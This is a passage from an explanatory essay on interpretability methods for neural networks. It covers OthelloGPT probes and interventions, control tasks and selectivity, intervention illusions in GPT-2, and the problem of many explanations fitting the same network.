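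The interventions also provide evidence for the third requirement. When a researcher edits the activations to make E6 black, they no longer match the game that was played, and the network predicts moves that would be legal if E6 were black. But the researcher created these errors, and it would be more convincing to find ordinary games in which the activations are wrong about a square and the network makes the corresponding mistake. Such cases must be rare, because the network's first choice is illegal once in 10,000 moves. The probes become less accurate late in the game, but Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether the network was failing to work out the board or no longer needed all of it.

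Not everyone accepts the third requirement. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers it redundant for its own purposes, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out of its tests for whether something is a representation. The requirement is still useful in experiments because it lets researchers predict which mistake a network will make, not just that it will perform worse.

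### Probes that memorise the answers

A probe is a trained model, so it may have learned the task instead of reading the answer from the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure this. If the probe's task is to label words as nouns or verbs, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary one of those labels at random. "Dog" might be labelled a verb, and it would keep that label wherever it appears. Grammatical knowledge in the activations can't help the probe predict these random labels, so it has to memorise them word by word.

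Suppose two probes each label 97 of 100 words correctly in the real task. In the control task, the first gets 93 right and the second gets 71. The first probe can memorise almost anything, so its 97 is weak evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores selectivity, which is 4 for the first probe and 26 for the second. They got very similar results for ELMo, an early language model, using 45 parts of speech.

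| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |

Selectivity can also reverse a conclusion about which layer of a network best represents a property. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because that layer made it easier to identify each word and match it to its usual part of speech.

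*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) rejects the distinction between a probe reading an answer and a probe learning the task. Activations are computed from the input, so they cannot contain more information about it than the input does. To measure how much they contain, researchers should use the best probe they can build. This argument is partly right about OthelloGPT. The list of moves already contains the whole board, so finding it in the activations would not be a discovery by itself. But researchers also found that a very simple probe could read the board and that the network used it, and measuring the amount of information would not show either of these things.

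Control tasks can also mislead. The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48 per cent on random labels. By that measure it would be the least selective probe in the study, but another test had indicated the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether success on random labels must come entirely from the probe.

Researchers still use control tasks, and adapt them to whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether its probes were only detecting an activation's position in the chain of thought. One of its controls shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

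### Interventions that open an unused path

An intervention can produce exactly the predicted behaviour and still be misleading about how a network works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that just repeats its input. It has three hidden values:

- The first is a copy of the input, but the output ignores it.
- The second is always 0, but the output would add twice its value if it were anything else.
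- The third is a copy of the input, and the output adds it.

For an input of 3, the hidden values are (3, 0, 3) and the output is 2×0 + 3 = 3. For an input of 7, they are (7, 0, 7) and the output is 7. In both cases, the output comes entirely from the third value.

Suppose a researcher suspects that the network holds its input in the sum of the first two values. The sum equals the input in both runs, 3 in one and 7 in the other, so a probe would support the idea. To test it, the researcher takes the run with input 3 and adds 2 to each of the two values, which raises their sum to 7. The hidden values become (5, 2, 3), and the output is 2×2 + 3 = 7. The network now gives the output it would give for an input of 7, but only because the intervention switched on the second value, which the network never uses in normal operation.

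Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model should complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, then John gave some milk to" with "Mary". They used an automated search to find a direction in one layer's perceptron that seemed to record which name came first. When they replaced the value along this direction with its value from a sentence with the names in the other order, the model's preference for "Mary" fell by 46.7 per cent.

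Two checks exposed the problem. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that could not affect the output on its own, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent. When they replaced all of the perceptron's activations instead of one direction, the preference for "Mary" became slightly stronger. A direction elsewhere in the model reversed the preference, and still did so after the same kind of removal.

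The Othello interventions are less exposed to this problem. Researchers found the "mine" and "yours" directions by reading ordinary activations, not by searching for whatever would change the output. They also added these directions to the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, and Makelov and colleagues think such illusions are less likely there.

Whether a path counts as unused can depend on how one describes the network. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the three hidden values of their small network into a new set of three makes the misleading direction the one that carries the signal. They argue that real models can't be redescribed this way, because the rotation would have to mix values from different components.

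### Many explanations that fit

Even if every intervention works as predicted, another explanation may predict the same results. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The researchers asked which method the network used, since there are several, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

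They tried both strategies that researchers use on larger models. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that does the job alone, and then interpret its units. They found 85 circuits that worked perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. The second is to start with an algorithm and look for its intermediate steps inside the network, using interventions to confirm the match. They tried just two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

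As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation, and choosing by simplicity could not narrow them to one.

The task these networks learned had only four possible inputs, too few to rule out many explanations. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several logical functions at once. An explanation of OthelloGPT has to fit thousands of positions on 64 squares, so a wrong one has many more chances to fail. This is a reason to expect less ambiguity, but nobody can check by listing every possible explanation of a network that size.

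One can also deny that the ambiguity matters. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov's paper by defending their search method on the grounds that its explanations still let people predict and control a model. That is enough for someone who only wants to change a model's behaviour, but not for someone who wants to know how the model encodes information, because the competing explanations differ on that point.

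*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result about the second strategy. For the sentence about Mary and John, a researcher might propose the algorithm "find the name that occurs twice, then choose the other one". The researcher then looks for a map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables and back. To test the map, the researcher copies a variable's value from one sentence into another, in both the algorithm and the network, and checks whether their answers agree.

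If the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild conditions it can match any network to any algorithm. Two of the conditions are that different inputs produce different activations and that each possible output has some activation that produces it. Roughly, the map can identify the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's variables itself, and translate the result into an activation that produces the required answer. Anderson's argument about mental images also relied on translating back and forth, but he considered only behaviour. Sutter and colleagues show that intervening inside the network does not remove the problem if the translation is unrestricted. In practice, their maps achieved a perfect score on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

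### Restricting the search

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, which cannot do the algorithm's work themselves. Sutter and colleagues agree that this removes the problem, but the restriction also assumes that networks encode information linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody has yet found a clear exception in a pretrained large language model, but small networks trained to repeat sequences do encode information nonlinearly. Applying the restriction mechanically can also hide what a network represents. In the Othello case, a researcher who allowed only linear maps and looked only for black and white would have missed the board.

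An analysis that allows any linear map also leaves some questions about format open. It treats the copying network and the early-adding one as equivalent, because the table Q that turned the first into the second is a linear map. It can show that a network holds a sum along some direction, but not whether a single unit holds it.

Testing on new inputs catches maps and probes that have only memorised their examples. Garg gives an example from research on whether language models represent truth. For statements comparing two numbers, a classifier given only the wording could tell true from false with 97 to 99 per cent accuracy, so a probe's success there meant little. But on statements about Spanish translations, the same classifier was no better than guessing, while a probe trained on the number statements was 97 per cent accurate. The probe had therefore learned something other than the wording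 of the number statements. Testing on new inputs is less effective against a probe or map that has learned to carry out the whole task itself, since it could succeed on those inputs too.

Untrained networks are most useful here. If a method finds an algorithm just as easily in random weights, its success is not evidence of what the network has learned. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler and simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training went on, so how simple a map can be is more informative than whether one exists. OthelloGPT does well by this standard. A linear probe read 99.6 per cent of the squares correctly after training, whereas even a nonlinear probe got about a quarter of them wrong before training.
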